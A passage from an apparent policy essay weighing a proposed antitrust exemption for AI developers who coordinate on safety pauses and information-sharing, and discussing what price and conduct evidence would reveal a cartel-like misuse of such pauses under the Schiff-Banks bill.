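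Bad motives alone prove equally little. If a developer supported an exemption for reporting security flaws only to improve its image before selling shares, the reports would lead to just as many repairs. So neither the charge that the request is a ruse nor Karpf's concession that Amodei means what he says settles whether Congress should grant the exemption.

Companies' motives matter more when a statute leaves them more to decide. A selfish company would have few ways to misuse a statute that permitted only the exchange of technical details about listed dangers. But the public would depend heavily on companies' good faith if Congress let them choose when a pause began, whom it covered and when it ended. The Schiff-Banks bill leaves those choices about delays to the companies, subject to proof of purpose, so the critics' doubts about motive apply more strongly to that part of the bill.

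### What evidence would show entrenchment

Baasch's description of the market in March 2026, with at least five frontier developers that often changed position, provides a rough baseline. If Congress passed an exemption and the same companies held the same places three years later, that would be a reason to investigate whether the exemption had entrenched them, but not proof that it had. The cost of computing power might have driven the others out anyway, or the leaders might have built better models.

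Prices would be more informative, especially the price of a given level of capability. That price should keep falling even during a pause in training new models, as developers find cheaper ways to run the ones they have. If the decline stopped when a pause began and resumed when it ended, customers would have good reason to suspect that the companies had used the pause to avoid competing. A researcher could also check the prices of products that the pause did not cover. For instance, if developers had agreed to hold back only models with advanced biological skills, the pause should not have affected the prices of image generators, and a difference between the two price trends would be harder to explain by the cost of chips.

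How the agreements worked in practice would also provide evidence. A pause that ended soon after the developers met their safety threshold would look like a safety measure, while one that the companies repeatedly extended for new reasons would look more like a cartel, particularly if the extensions came just before a competitor was ready to launch. Investigators could also check whether the companies had turned away qualified applicants from an information-sharing group, and whether startups that gave up did so because of the cost of meeting a common standard.

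Outsiders could collect most of the price data but not the terms of the pauses. The secrecy rule in the Schiff-Banks bill would also stop the Justice Department from passing the companies' notices to the FTC for the kind of review that the Antitrust Modernization Commission recommended. The FTC could still order the companies to hand over documents for an industry study, as it did in 2024 to examine Microsoft, Amazon and Google's investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. But that study took a year, and a pause might already have caused harm by then. Congress could avoid the delay by requiring the companies to publish the scope and length of each pause when it begins and to keep only the dangerous technical details secret.
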